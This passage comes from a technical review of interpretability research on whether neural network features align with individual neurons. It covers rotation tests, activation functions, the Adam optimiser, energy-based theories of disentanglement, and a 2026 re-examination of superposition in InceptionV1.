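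The researchers think this supports the idea that privileged axes improve performance. But the soft-matching score depends on what a layer represents as well as on its axes. A network's similarity to a reference can fall because its features are rotated or because it failed to learn them, and failing to learn them would reduce accuracy whatever the axes. Moving a network towards a trained reference could also improve accuracy by passing on good features. A cleaner test would hold the layer's geometry constant and vary only the axes.

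### Twelve language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the rotation test to 12 language models from six families. They studied the residual stream, where no activation function acts on each coordinate separately.

They gave the models 627 sentences and compared one of them, Pythia-160M, with each of the others and with a copy trained from a different random start. Using some of the sentences, they matched each coordinate in one model to the most correlated coordinate in the other. They then measured the correlation of these pairs on the remaining sentences, so that chance matches would not inflate the score.

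The average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive in all 12 pairs. The two copies of Pythia-160M had a higher correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Shared architecture therefore made the models more alike, but their agreement did not depend noticeably more on the native axes.

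The effect is very consistent but very small. Rotated axes achieve more than 90% of the native score, so most of the measured agreement does not depend on the axes. De Varda and colleagues also trained a rotation to maximise the match, then tested it on held-out sentences. The trained rotation scored substantially higher than the native axes for every model, so the models share structure that is mostly not aligned with their coordinates. The researchers call the axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available.

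The order was the same when they replaced the second model with brain scans of people reading the sentences, or with linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. For the brain scans, a random rotation lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another.

Most of the preference for native axes seems to come from training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random initialisation and data order, the gap between native and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 by the end. The optimiser is one possible cause.

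Axes seem to matter more in perception than in language. De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes lie much closer to the best rotation in the sensory cortices and convolutional networks that Khosla and colleagues studied than in language models. They suggest that language may require a network to reuse the same coordinates for many purposes, from grammar to meaning, but leave the cause open.

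A small average can also hide a minority of neurons that match well. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons in layers that do apply an activation function to each neuron. They compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starts. For each neuron in one copy, they took its best correlation with a neuron in another copy and subtracted its best correlation with a randomly mixed version of the other copy's neurons. Averaged over the other four copies, this difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1%) in the medium-sized model and about 4% of neurons in the small model.

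These few neurons usually had clear interpretations. For example, one responds almost only when the previous piece of text contains a comma. They were also silent most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects a single rare feature. So the GPT-2 neurons that recur most reliably also tend to correspond more closely to single features.

### A shared axis can still be mixed

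However, a neuron can recur across networks without having a single meaning. If one neuron in each of two networks responds to both cats and cars, the two neurons match perfectly, and rotating either layer would spoil the match. The rotation test therefore can't distinguish this pair from two neurons that respond only to cats. De Varda and colleagues make the same point about their own results: a coordinate can carry more information about a property than a random direction does and still respond to other things.

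Conversely, two networks can share features that are hard to detect because their neurons mix them differently. Longon and colleagues describe one network whose neurons combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and another whose neurons combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Each neuron shares only one of its two features with its best match in the other network, so their correlation is only 0.5 if the features are uncorrelated and equally strong. The researchers found a similar pattern in toy networks trained from different random starts. The networks learned many of the same features but mixed them differently, and when the researchers compared how neurons combined these shared features, almost none had a match above 0.5.

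It is unclear whether full-sized networks do the same. Longon and colleagues raise the possibility that these networks converge on similar mixtures. If so, the axes shared by networks and brains could be polysemantic too.

Knowing whether the same mixtures recur across networks would also help explain where they come from. In Lecomte and colleagues' model of chance collisions, any two features have a probability of about $1/(2m)$ of landing on the same neuron in a layer of $m$ neurons. With 512 neurons, that is roughly one in 1,000, so a pair of features that shares a neuron in one network would almost never do so in another. If the same unrelated subjects shared a neuron in many networks, random starting weights would be a poor explanation.

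Such a result could still have several explanations. Networks with too few neurons might consistently combine features that rarely occur together, although the toy networks show that different networks need not choose the same combinations. The things the neuron responds to might also share a visual property that people have overlooked, in which case the neuron would represent a single feature. Li and colleagues proposed such a study in 2015. They wanted to match neurons that respond to both wheels and faces across networks, to find out whether these neurons are learned consistently because they are helpful or are just imperfect results of training.

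## Activation functions, optimisers and other causes in the design of the network

Comparing finished networks can show that training favoured certain axes, but not why. To find the cause, researchers have changed one part of a network's design or training at a time and checked whether alignment changed. The main candidates are the activation function, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and penalties on neuron activity.

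### An activation function designed for alignment

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make the neurons of language models easier to interpret by replacing their activation function. The usual choice, GeLU, is a smooth relative of ReLU that acts on each neuron separately. The replacement, SoLU, makes neurons compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

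The fraction is close to 1 if neuron $i$ is far more active than all the others, and smaller if several neurons are equally active. For example, suppose a layer of four neurons has two features of equal strength. The first lies along a single neuron and produces the activations (4, 0, 0, 0), which SoLU turns into (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The second is spread over two neurons, and SoLU turns its activations from (2.83, 2.83, 0, 0) into (1.34, 1.34, 0, 0). This reduces its length from 4 to 1.9, so a feature loses much less strength if it lies along a single neuron.

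Three of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing whether the model used SoLU. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at about 20 pieces of text that strongly activated it. A neuron counted as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers don't know why the gain shrank, but neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer to recognise.

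Models with SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step called LayerNorm after SoLU removed this loss in performance. But LayerNorm rescales every activation vector to a standard size, so the two vectors in the example end up equally long again. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore still reach the next layer at full strength when no stronger, aligned feature is present. The judges looked at activations before LayerNorm, where such features are small and easy to miss.

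Elhage and colleagues found some evidence of this. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". Unrelated text was much more common among weak activations after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, and the researcher wasn't blinded.

"Softmax Linear Units" treats the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the models did worse when SoLU suppressed features spread across many neurons and recovered when LayerNorm let those features through. But LayerNorm could also have helped by keeping activations at a manageable scale, which was the original reason for adding it. LayerNorm also accounted for some of the gain in interpretability: a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the model with neither and the model with both.

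The researchers have since lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many things when weakly active. The experiment is good evidence that an activation function can change which inputs activate neurons most strongly, but much weaker evidence that SoLU reduced mixing overall.

### Outliers and the Adam optimiser

The residual stream of a transformer has no activation function acting on its coordinates, yet unusually large values concentrate in some of them. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues measured this effect using kurtosis, the average fourth power of standardised values, taken here over the coordinates of an activation vector. If features point in random directions, the coordinates roughly follow a bell curve and the kurtosis is about 3. If one coordinate out of 100 is large and the rest are zero, the kurtosis is nearly 100. The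 trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations.

Normalisation was the first suspected cause of the outliers, because standard LayerNorm treats the coordinates slightly differently from other directions. Replacing it with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the outliers.

Rounding was another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add large and small numbers together, so a network might benefit from keeping them in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers trained two models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation each time a layer read from or wrote to the stream. Both learned as well as an ordinary model, which is hard to explain if training relies on particular axes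 to limit rounding errors.

In both models, the kurtosis of the stream itself was about 3. In the model with a single shared rotation, the outliers reappeared in the axes that the layers used for computation. In the model with separate rotations, they almost disappeared in the layers' axes too. The outliers therefore seem to occur only when many layers work in the same axes.

That left Adam, a widely used optimiser, as the main suspected cause. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Adam also divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its typical size. On the first step, this leaves little more than the gradient's sign. For two weights with the gradient (1, 0), Adam's step is proportional to (1, 0). If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), but Adam's step becomes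 (1, 1), which is 41% longer. Gradient descent's step would be the same length in both cases.

Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively, because they had reached that conclusion by ruling out other causes. Caples and Neuhaus tested it directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter language model once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which averages gradients over recent steps and still treats all directions alike. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value of 3 with Adam, but stayed at about 3 throughout training with gradient descent. The gradient descent run did, however, take about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

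This is strong evidence that Adam caused the outliers in this small model, but Caples and Neuhaus leave open how it did so. In the two-weight example, Adam takes longer steps along the diagonal, which does not obviously favour features along the axes. An outlier is also just a large value in one coordinate and need not represent a single feature. Caples and Neuhaus mention only early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders line up with the outlier coordinates.

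*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows which optimisers depend on the axes in models that multiply two weight matrices, $W = UV^\top$. Rotating both factors by the same matrix $Q$ leaves the product unchanged, as in a pair of linear layers.

Singh used an earlier theorem to show that an update rule based only on the current gradient $G$ respects this rotation exactly when it has the form $H(GG^\top)\,G$, where the matrix $H$ depends only on $GG^\top$. Gradient descent has this form, and the optimisers Muon and Shampoo also respect the rotation. Adam, RMSProp and Lion do not, because they apply a non-linear function to each entry separately. Adam does respect changes that only reorder the axes or flip their signs.

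Singh rotated the attention weights in copies of a transformer in different ways, without changing the function they computed. The copies stayed equivalent when trained with gradient descent but diverged at the first step with Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their rotated weight matrices differed by 56%. The axes along which Adam scales its updates therefore influence which solution training finds, though Singh did not test whether features lie along them.

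Some evidence also comes from image networks. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) compares Adam with SOAP, an optimiser that rotates the axes before rescaling. It reports that Adam concentrates outliers in single coordinates and that SOAP spreads the variation over many directions.

Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, looked for specialised neurons in layers with no activation function at their output. They used the layers of several image networks to predict one person's brain responses to photographs, then refitted the prediction using only the neurons with the largest weights. If a few neurons predict the responses better than the same number of randomly rotated axes, the relevant information is concentrated in those neurons.

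This was the case in some vision transformers. In some of them, the neurons even did as well as the layer's principal components, the axes that capture the most variation. With the same architecture, specialisation was also greater after training on captions or without labels than after training on ImageNet labels. Robinson and Bonner consider the optimiser a leading explanation, but they compared training methods and did not vary the optimiser on its own.

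Adam can't explain the alignment in every image network. Szegedy and colleagues trained the original InceptionV1 using gradient descent with momentum, so something else must have made its features tend to align with individual neurons.

### Moving the activation function's axes

In an ordinary network, the activation function acts along the neuron axes, so it is hard to tell whether activation vectors cluster there because of the function or because those axes are special in some other way. Bird separated the two by applying the function along different axes. Ordinary tanh squashes each neuron's value to between −1 and 1. The rotated version squashes the activation vector's components along any chosen set of perpendicular directions $b_i$:

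$$\sigma(x) = \sum_i \tanh(x \cdot b_i)\, b_i.$$

For two neurons and the input (2, 0), ordinary tanh gives (0.96, 0). If tanh is instead applied along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the input's components are 1.41 and −1.41. Tanh maps these to 0.89 and −0.89, which gives (1.26, 0) in the original neuron coordinates. The special directions for this function are the diagonals, and the neuron axes are no different from other directions between the diagonals.

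Bird used this function in autoencoders trained on pictures from MNIST and CIFAR. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a small hidden layer and reconstructs it from there. To make the activation function the only likely source of special axes, Bird trained with gradient descent and momentum, started from normally distributed weights, and used no normalisation or regularisation. Bird also avoided classification, because an output layer with one neuron per class has special axes of its own.

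The Spotlight Resonance Method then measures where the hidden layer's activation vectors lie:

1. Choose two of the function's special directions, $b_i$ and $b_j$. Together they define a plane.
2. Point a cone along $b_i$ and rotate it through a full circle within that plane.
3. At each angle $\theta$, calculate the fraction of activation vectors inside the cone:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{\big|\{d \in D : \hat d \cdot R(\theta)\, b_i \ge \epsilon\}\big|}{|D|}.$$

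Here $D$ is the set of activation vectors, $\hat d$ is the vector $d$ scaled to length 1, and $R(\theta)$ is the rotation.

4. Repeat this for every pair of directions and average the curves.
5. Make a reference curve by applying the same steps to the special directions themselves, in place of the activation vectors.

The threshold $\epsilon$ is the cosine of the angle between the centre of the cone and its edge, so the usual cone of about 26 degrees corresponds to a threshold of 0.9. In two dimensions, a cone pointing along the first axis includes (1, 0.2), which is 11 degrees away, but not (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away. The measured curve rises and falls with the reference curve if the vectors cluster around the special directions, and peaks where the reference curve is lowest if they cluster halfway between those directions.

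In the main example, an MNIST autoencoder with 24 hidden neurons, the function had 48 special directions, one for each end of its 24 axes. Before training, the cone contained very few vectors at any angle. After training, the average curve closely followed the reference curve. This network had no activation function before the hidden layer, so the clustering had to come from changes to the weights rather than directly from squashing the values.

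As a control, Bird measured a similar trained network using two other sets of axes. Random axes gave no signal, and the neuron axes gave one small peak but no regular rise and fall. The activation vectors had therefore clustered around the function's axes rather than the neurons. This is the clearest evidence that an activation function can cause clustering, because moving its axes moved the clusters.

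In some planes the peaks contained around 90% of the pictures, but in many others the curve stayed near zero, perhaps because the vectors had clustered around only some of the directions. A few networks showed no signal until Bird lowered the threshold to about 0.7, which widens the cone to 46 degrees on each side.

Some vectors also clustered between the special directions, in a few planes of the larger MNIST networks and consistently in small networks whose activation function had just one more special direction than the layer had neurons. In larger networks with such a function, vectors clustered around the special directions as usual. When there were many more special directions than neurons, both kinds of clustering occurred. Bird suggests that clustering between axes may give a network more room to store patterns. A layer with 10 neurons has only 20 axis directions, counting both signs,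 but 1,024 diagonals on which every neuron has the same absolute value. However, many of these diagonals are close together, so patterns stored on them would interfere more.

### What the clusters represent

To test whether the clusters were meaningful, Bird split the pictures by class and subtracted the number of vectors in the opposite cone, so that positive and negative activations did not count as the same response. Along one axis in a CIFAR network, ships and aeroplanes gave strongly negative values, and frogs, horses and trucks gave positive ones. Bird interprets this axis as separating pictures with sky or water from pictures of woodland. Another axis separated vehicles from pets.

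A third axis gave positive values for dogs, frogs, cats and cars. Bird suggests that it detects eyes and also responds to car headlights because they look similar, but it could just as easily represent a mix of features. Bird chose these planes by hand, and some other axes did not distinguish the classes at all. The class labels are also too broad to show whether an axis represents eyes, fur or something else.

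All the networks were small, fully connected autoencoders. The experiments establish a cause of clustering in these networks, but they do not show how strong that cause is in a large convolutional classifier or whether it makes individual neurons monosemantic.

### Removing the axes

Bird's follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compares ordinary tanh with the isotropic version, which squashes only the length of the activation vector. The two functions are identical along the neuron axes and differ elsewhere. Both turn (1, 0) into (0.76, 0), but ordinary tanh turns (1, 1) into (0.76, 0.76) and the isotropic version turns it into (0.63, 0.63). The paper also makes this comparison with variants of Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values without setting them to zero.

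With ordinary activation functions, the hidden activations tended to form separate clusters arranged around the axes, whereas with isotropic functions, which have no special axes, they tended to stay spread out continuously. An isotropic network can still form clusters if the data lead to them, but the function does not favour placing them on particular axes. The first study had shown that clusters follow the function's axes when those axes move. The second found that clusters arranged around the axes mostly disappear when the function is isotropic and the rest of the network is also designed to treat all directions alike.

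Clustering was also associated with higher reconstruction error, which Bird treats as a preliminary sign that clustering can be harmful. By contrast, Srivastava and colleagues found higher accuracy in networks whose axes they had pulled towards those of a reference network. They suggest that activation functions like ReLU make certain axes useful, but their comparison varied this pull, not the activation function. The two findings may be compatible, since clustering could discard detail that is necessary for reconstruction but not for classification.

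### Why alignment might be imperfect

Bird offers two conjectures about why features in ordinary networks line up with neurons only imperfectly. Neither requires a shortage of neurons.

One possible explanation for mixed neurons is that several parts of a network each favour their own axes and interfere with one another. Besides the activation function, these parts could include the starting weights, normalisation, regularisation, the optimiser and the output layer. But many of them act on neurons one at a time, so in an ordinary image network they should often favour the same axes and reinforce each other. Interference can explain mixed neurons only if something favours other directions. Bird mentions dropout as a possible example, which fits Marshall and Kirchner's argument that dropout encourages networks to spread information over several neurons.

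Bird also conjectures that the shape of the activation function makes imperfect alignment useful for the computation. This is more plausible given the networks whose activations clustered between the special directions, because the function clearly affected those activations without pulling them onto the directions themselves. But those experiments changed the number and arrangement of the special directions. A direct test would keep the directions fixed and vary how sharply the function bends.

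Both conjectures remain untested. Bird deliberately removed the competing influences from the autoencoders, so the experiments could not show how those influences interact. One could add them back one at a time and measure the clustering each time. If alignment became worse, one would still have to check what single neurons respond to, because activation vectors can move away from an axis without the corresponding neuron starting to respond to both cats and cars.

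### The cost of keeping activity positive

Bird's experiments identify a cause of clustering but do not explain why separate features should end up on separate neurons. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on two properties of neurons in the brain: their firing rates can't be negative, and their activity uses energy. ReLU imposes the first condition on artificial neurons, and a penalty on large activations imposes the second.

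Suppose a layer has to represent two independent quantities, $e_1$ and $e_2$, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The neurons can't be negative, so each needs a constant added to its value. If each neuron represents one quantity, a constant of 1 is enough:

$$z_1 = e_1 + 1, \qquad z_2 = e_2 + 1.$$

The average of $z_1^2$ is the variance of $e_1$ plus the square of the constant, or 1/3 + 1 = 1.33. The total energy for both neurons is 2.67. If the representation is rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons carry $0.71e_1 + 0.71e_2$ and $0.71e_1 - 0.71e_2$. Each can fall as low as −1.41, so each needs a constant of 1.41. The energy per neuron rises to 1/3 + 2 = 2.33, and the total to 4.67. Both versions carry the same information, but the rotated one uses 75% more energy. If negative values were allowed, neither version would need a constant, and each would use a total of 0.67.

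Whittington and colleagues proved that, for independent quantities with the same symmetric range and variance, a linear representation with a fixed total variance uses the least energy when each neuron represents at most one quantity. They also proved a version for networks that must reconstruct mixed input data. The second theorem, as published, was false because it left out necessary assumptions, and they have since corrected it.

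They then trained networks with ReLU and penalties on both activity and weights. In a shallow linear network with six underlying quantities, neurons specialised only when all the constraints were present. Penalties that only favoured having few active neurons did not make neurons specialise. On Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated pictures with six varying properties, adding a ReLU to a standard type of autoencoder made its hidden neurons better at representing the properties separately.

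In deep networks trained on non-linear data, early layers stayed mixed and later layers separated the quantities. This is the opposite of the trend in InceptionV1, where later neurons look more mixed. The theory explains the separation near the output, because the quantities there are linearly related to the target. InceptionV1 has to represent far more than six properties, so it may have too few neurons, unlike these networks.

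Real features are rarely independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found that features don't have to be independent to be represented by separate neurons, and that separation depends mostly on which extreme values occur together. In the example, a neuron that carries $e_1 + e_2$ needs a constant of 2 if both quantities can be −1 at once. Ignoring correlations, mixing saves energy if the square of this constant is smaller than the sum of the squares for two separate neurons. Here the square is 4 and the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so separate neurons use less energy. If $e_1 + e_2$ never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a constant of only 1.2, whose square is 1.44, so mixing uses less energy.

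In one of their tests, removing a single data point changed the best representation from separate to mixed. They also trained ReLU networks to report the position of one bright pixel in a simple picture as a region and a place within that region. Removing combinations of extreme values caused much more mixing than adding correlations that kept those combinations.

This condition suggests that cats and cars should have separate neurons, because pictures with neither and pictures with only one are both common, and these are the extreme combinations that matter. But the theory of Dorrell and colleagues assumes that the layer has more neurons than quantities to represent, and that later layers can recover every quantity exactly. It gives a good reason to expect each neuron in such layers to represent a single quantity. It doesn't cover layers where neurons are scarce, so the cat-and-car neuron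 is not evidence against it.

### Separate functions that share neurons

If non-negative activity helps to separate functions, networks whose neurons can also have negative activity should separate them less. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) report a comparison that fits this prediction. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 tasks modelled on psychology experiments. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive, and others used tanh, which can be positive or negative.

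The researchers compared two tasks that require different computations. In one, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it has to report which of two stimuli is stronger. They assigned some neurons to each task and removed one group at a time. Their score is high if removing a group harms its own task and spares the other. They repeated the test after a learned rotation of the activations, and again after a more general linear map that did not have to preserve right angles between directions.

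| How they divided the activations | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74% of the neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Searching for the best assignment of neurons to tasks raised the tanh network's score only to 0.08. The tanh network had partly separated the tasks, but along directions that did not match its neurons. This is a clear case of neurons looking mixed largely because of a rotation, though the tasks are much broader than features such as fur or wheels.

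The comparison supports the theory about non-negative activity, but it does not isolate non-negativity as the cause, because tanh also levels off at large values while softplus keeps growing. The comparison does not contradict Bird's finding that tanh makes activation vectors cluster around its axes, since vectors can cluster around an axis that two tasks share.

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate representations of content (what a picture shows) and style (how it looks) in image networks. They used pictures of the same scenes in different artistic styles to learn a linear map that separated the two. To test it, they found each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in the style part and in the content part. The style ratio below is the share of style-part neighbours that had the picture's style, divided by the share of content-part neighbours that did. The content ratio is the equivalent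 for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The results are for Swin-Base, a vision transformer.

| Map allowed | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| General linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

The researchers found no assignment of neurons that separated content from style, but a rotation partly separated them and a general linear map did much better. This gain suggests that the directions for content and style are not at right angles, although a more flexible map can also fit the training pictures more closely. The researchers tested the general map on new pictures and ran controls to check that the separation was not an artefact of the map. General linear maps also worked best in several other architectures. The main exception was the ResNet family, where a picture's neighbours rarely shared its style under any of the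 maps.

Unlike the experiment with recurrent networks, this one did not remove either part and test what the network could still do. The method also separates only very broad units, so it would not separate the two kinds of content in a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

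## The 2026 re-examination of InceptionV1 and later image networks

Theories of why neurons mix features rest on the assumption that some neurons do. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and helped make InceptionV1's mixed neurons famous, withdrew that interpretation in October 2026. Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

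Cammarata's explanation is that faults in the architecture made the late layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools then made those layers look incoherent. He doesn't claim that every neuron responds to a single thing. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, "clean" means that the network has a coherent organisation that people can read directly.

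Cammarata describes superposition as a second principle of learning. A network normally groups related things, but under superposition it starts to put unrelated things together once it runs out of neurons, because they don't interfere with each other. He thinks only the first principle, grouping related things, operates, so an overloaded neuron becomes broader or spreads into subjects close to the ones it already covers. Both accounts allow for a layer with too much to represent, but they differ on which things will end up on the same neuron.

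### The cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes

Cammarata now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. According to 雷峰网, the things that excite it include a fox's pointed face, flames, the front of a car and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

On this account, feature visualisation caused the original mistake. The optimisation adds to the picture anything that raises the neuron's activation. ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that the network's animal features are strong, and whiskers and fur appeared in the picture along with the V. Cammarata's team therefore tightened the constraints on the optimisation so that the picture has to excite the neuron along the same paths through the network as real photographs do. They also looked for whatever suppresses the neuron most.

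This answers Olah and colleagues' argument that the whiskers and car fronts in the optimised pictures rule out a shared property. If the optimiser adds such details by itself, they are weak evidence of what the neuron detects. The flames and water jets also pass the test AISafety.info proposed for "sleekness", because they have the supposed shared property and are neither cats nor cars.

A handful of well-chosen pictures can't show how much of the neuron's activity the V shape explains. The work on curve detectors set a much higher standard by using artificial drawings, hand-sorted photographs and an analysis of the weights. One could test 4e:55 with drawings of plain Vs at many angles, and with photographs of cats and cars in which the whiskers or headlights are visible but the V is not. If whiskers alone activate the neuron, the V explains at most part of its activity. The V-shape explanation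 must also account for the cat legs that *Zoom In* mentioned.

A round object such as a ball might give the neuron a value of −5 before ReLU, and a blank wall might give it −0.1. ReLU turns both into 0, so later layers receive the same output from the neuron in either case. Knowing what suppresses a neuron helps to work out which patterns its weights detect, but the neuron doesn't pass on separate information about what suppresses it.

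### The car signal in the dog neurons

The other famous case is the car detector in block 4c that sends its output to apparent dog detectors in the next block. Cammarata and Olah had thought the network stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover it from that combination. Cammarata now writes that "nothing reads that combination". He also says this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second one.

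This objection concerns the weakest point of the original argument, which *Zoom In* did not test. 雷峰网 reports that Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and to cut its connections experimentally. The team concluded that the neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Optimised pictures had shown dogs because ImageNet contains far more dogs than cars. In the new reading, these neurons label the car signal "facing forward" before it passes to the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs.

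The car circuits may receive only part of the information in these neurons' combined activity, which would be consistent with the claim that nothing later in the network uses the combination. Suppose three of the neurons take the values (2, 1, 0) for a car and (1, 2, 1) for a dog, both seen from the front. Under superposition, a later neuron could detect cars with the weights (1, 0, −1), which give 2 for the car and 0 for the dog. On Cammarata's account, later neurons use these three only to detect that something faces the camera, and use other neurons, such as those for wheels and windows, to detect that it is a car.

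Replacing both patterns with their average, (1.5, 1.5, 0.5), could separate the two accounts. The later neuron would then get 1 in both cases. If the network became worse at telling cars from dogs, it must have been using the difference between the patterns.

Even if the car signal goes unused, these neurons may not be detecting "facing the camera", because the signal could have reached the many dog detectors by chance. Ruling this out would require showing that other symmetrical objects seen from the front also excite these neurons, and that dogs and cars seen from the side excite them much less. The second check is especially worthwhile because the car detector in 4c responds to wheels below windows, and wheels are easier to see from the side.

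### A newer architecture with the same data

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. According to 雷峰网, the estimate at the time was 5%. In the essay, Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons easily interpretable, with no change to the size of the model or the training data. He calls the result the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands.

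Other researchers had introduced these improvements to help deep layers learn. 雷峰网 names ConvNeXt as an example of the modern designs, and remarks that block 3b of InceptionV1 has no residual stream through which a signal could bypass it. The lack of such shortcuts could make late layers overflow, because anything the classifier needs has to pass through the neurons of every block on the way. If block 4c detects grass and the final layer needs that information, then 4d, 4e, 5a and 5b all have to use some of their capacity to pass it along. A shortcut carries the information past a block, which leaves that block's neurons free to compute something new.

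However, ConvNeXt also differs from InceptionV1 in its normalisation step, its smooth activation function and its training with a variant of Adam, an axis-dependent optimiser. Comparing the two networks can't show which of these changes matters. Batch normalisation is probably not enough by itself. The PyTorch version of InceptionV1 has it, and Black and colleagues still found a neuron there that responded to dog noses and metal poles, although they used older tools.

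Cammarata's best argument is that the photographs and the 1,000 labels stayed the same. If superposition arises because the data contain more useful features than the network has neurons, redesigning the network at the same size should not remove it. A defender of superposition could reply that a model's size usually means its number of weights, and a network with the same number of weights can have more neurons in a given layer. Shortcuts may also have moved the superposition to another part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons that read from it, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If image networks with shortcuts work the same way, their neurons could each represent a single feature while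 the path between them carries many features in superposition.

The 5% and 99% to 100% figures were also obtained with different tools. Better tools don't explain the whole change, because the original architecture still produced messy deep layers when Cammarata retrained it. According to 雷峰网, however, the new tools alone greatly raised the share of interpretable neurons in the original InceptionV1. Measuring how much the tools and the change in network each contributed would require examining both networks with both sets of tools.

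### Who judged the neurons

The team that proposed the hypothesis also reached this verdict. According to 雷峰网, a neuron meets the criterion if one can find a fairly clear explanation for it. Some earlier work used a stricter standard. In Elhage and colleagues' blind ratings of SoLU models, for example, one rule had to explain at least 80% of a neuron's strongest activations.

Cammarata does not rely heavily on exact percentages. In a note on his estimates for language models, he writes that the share of neurons with one job depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on "what you view as 'one thing'". He says any single score for cleanliness should be treated as a rough guide, and that he gave an approximate number because early reviewers felt lost without one. He has also put the retrained network online so others can inspect its neurons.

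The number of neurons examined matters for a figure this close to 100%. If a judge looks at 50 neurons chosen at random and finds no mixed ones, the true share of mixed neurons could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence). To show that the share is below 1%, the judge would need to look at about 300 neurons and find no mixed ones.

A high score also means more if random directions score low under the same procedure. Szegedy and colleagues were misled in 2013 because the top pictures for random directions looked coherent too. Newer visualisations could cause a similar problem, because a constraint that favours natural-looking pictures may produce a single subject for a neuron that responds to several. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes random directions as a baseline for language models. The same comparison would be valuable for the retrained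 image network.

### Networks with too little room

If a shortage of neurons makes networks use one neuron for unrelated things, smaller networks should do it more. Cammarata trained versions of his network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The small versions have a single car neuron that covers many kinds of car, which splits into neurons for specific cars in the larger versions.

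雷峰网 describes a harsher test on the original design, in which Cammarata cut block 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, although one might expect so few neurons, with no shortcut around the block, to each respond to a mix of unrelated features. One responded to curves and rings, combining the roles of ten curve detectors for different orientations. Two others covered a range of circular shapes that previously had separate detectors.

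These experiments are good evidence against the idea that scarcity always leads to arbitrary mixtures. They also point to a gap in the toy models of superposition, which take features as given and penalise confusing a saloon with a convertible as much as confusing it with a cat. A real network has to build its features from earlier ones. Saloons and convertibles share wheels, windows and headlights, so a neuron that detects both needs few extra connections, and performance suffers little if the network can no longer tell them apart.

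However, 3b is an early block, and the toy models predict the least mixing where features are common. Curves and edges are much more common than dog snouts. Even the curve neuron 3b:379, which prefers a single orientation, is active in 11% of cases. At about that frequency, the toy models give different predictions of how many neurons should be clean. Squeezing one of the last blocks in the same way would be a more informative test, because the features there are probably rarer.

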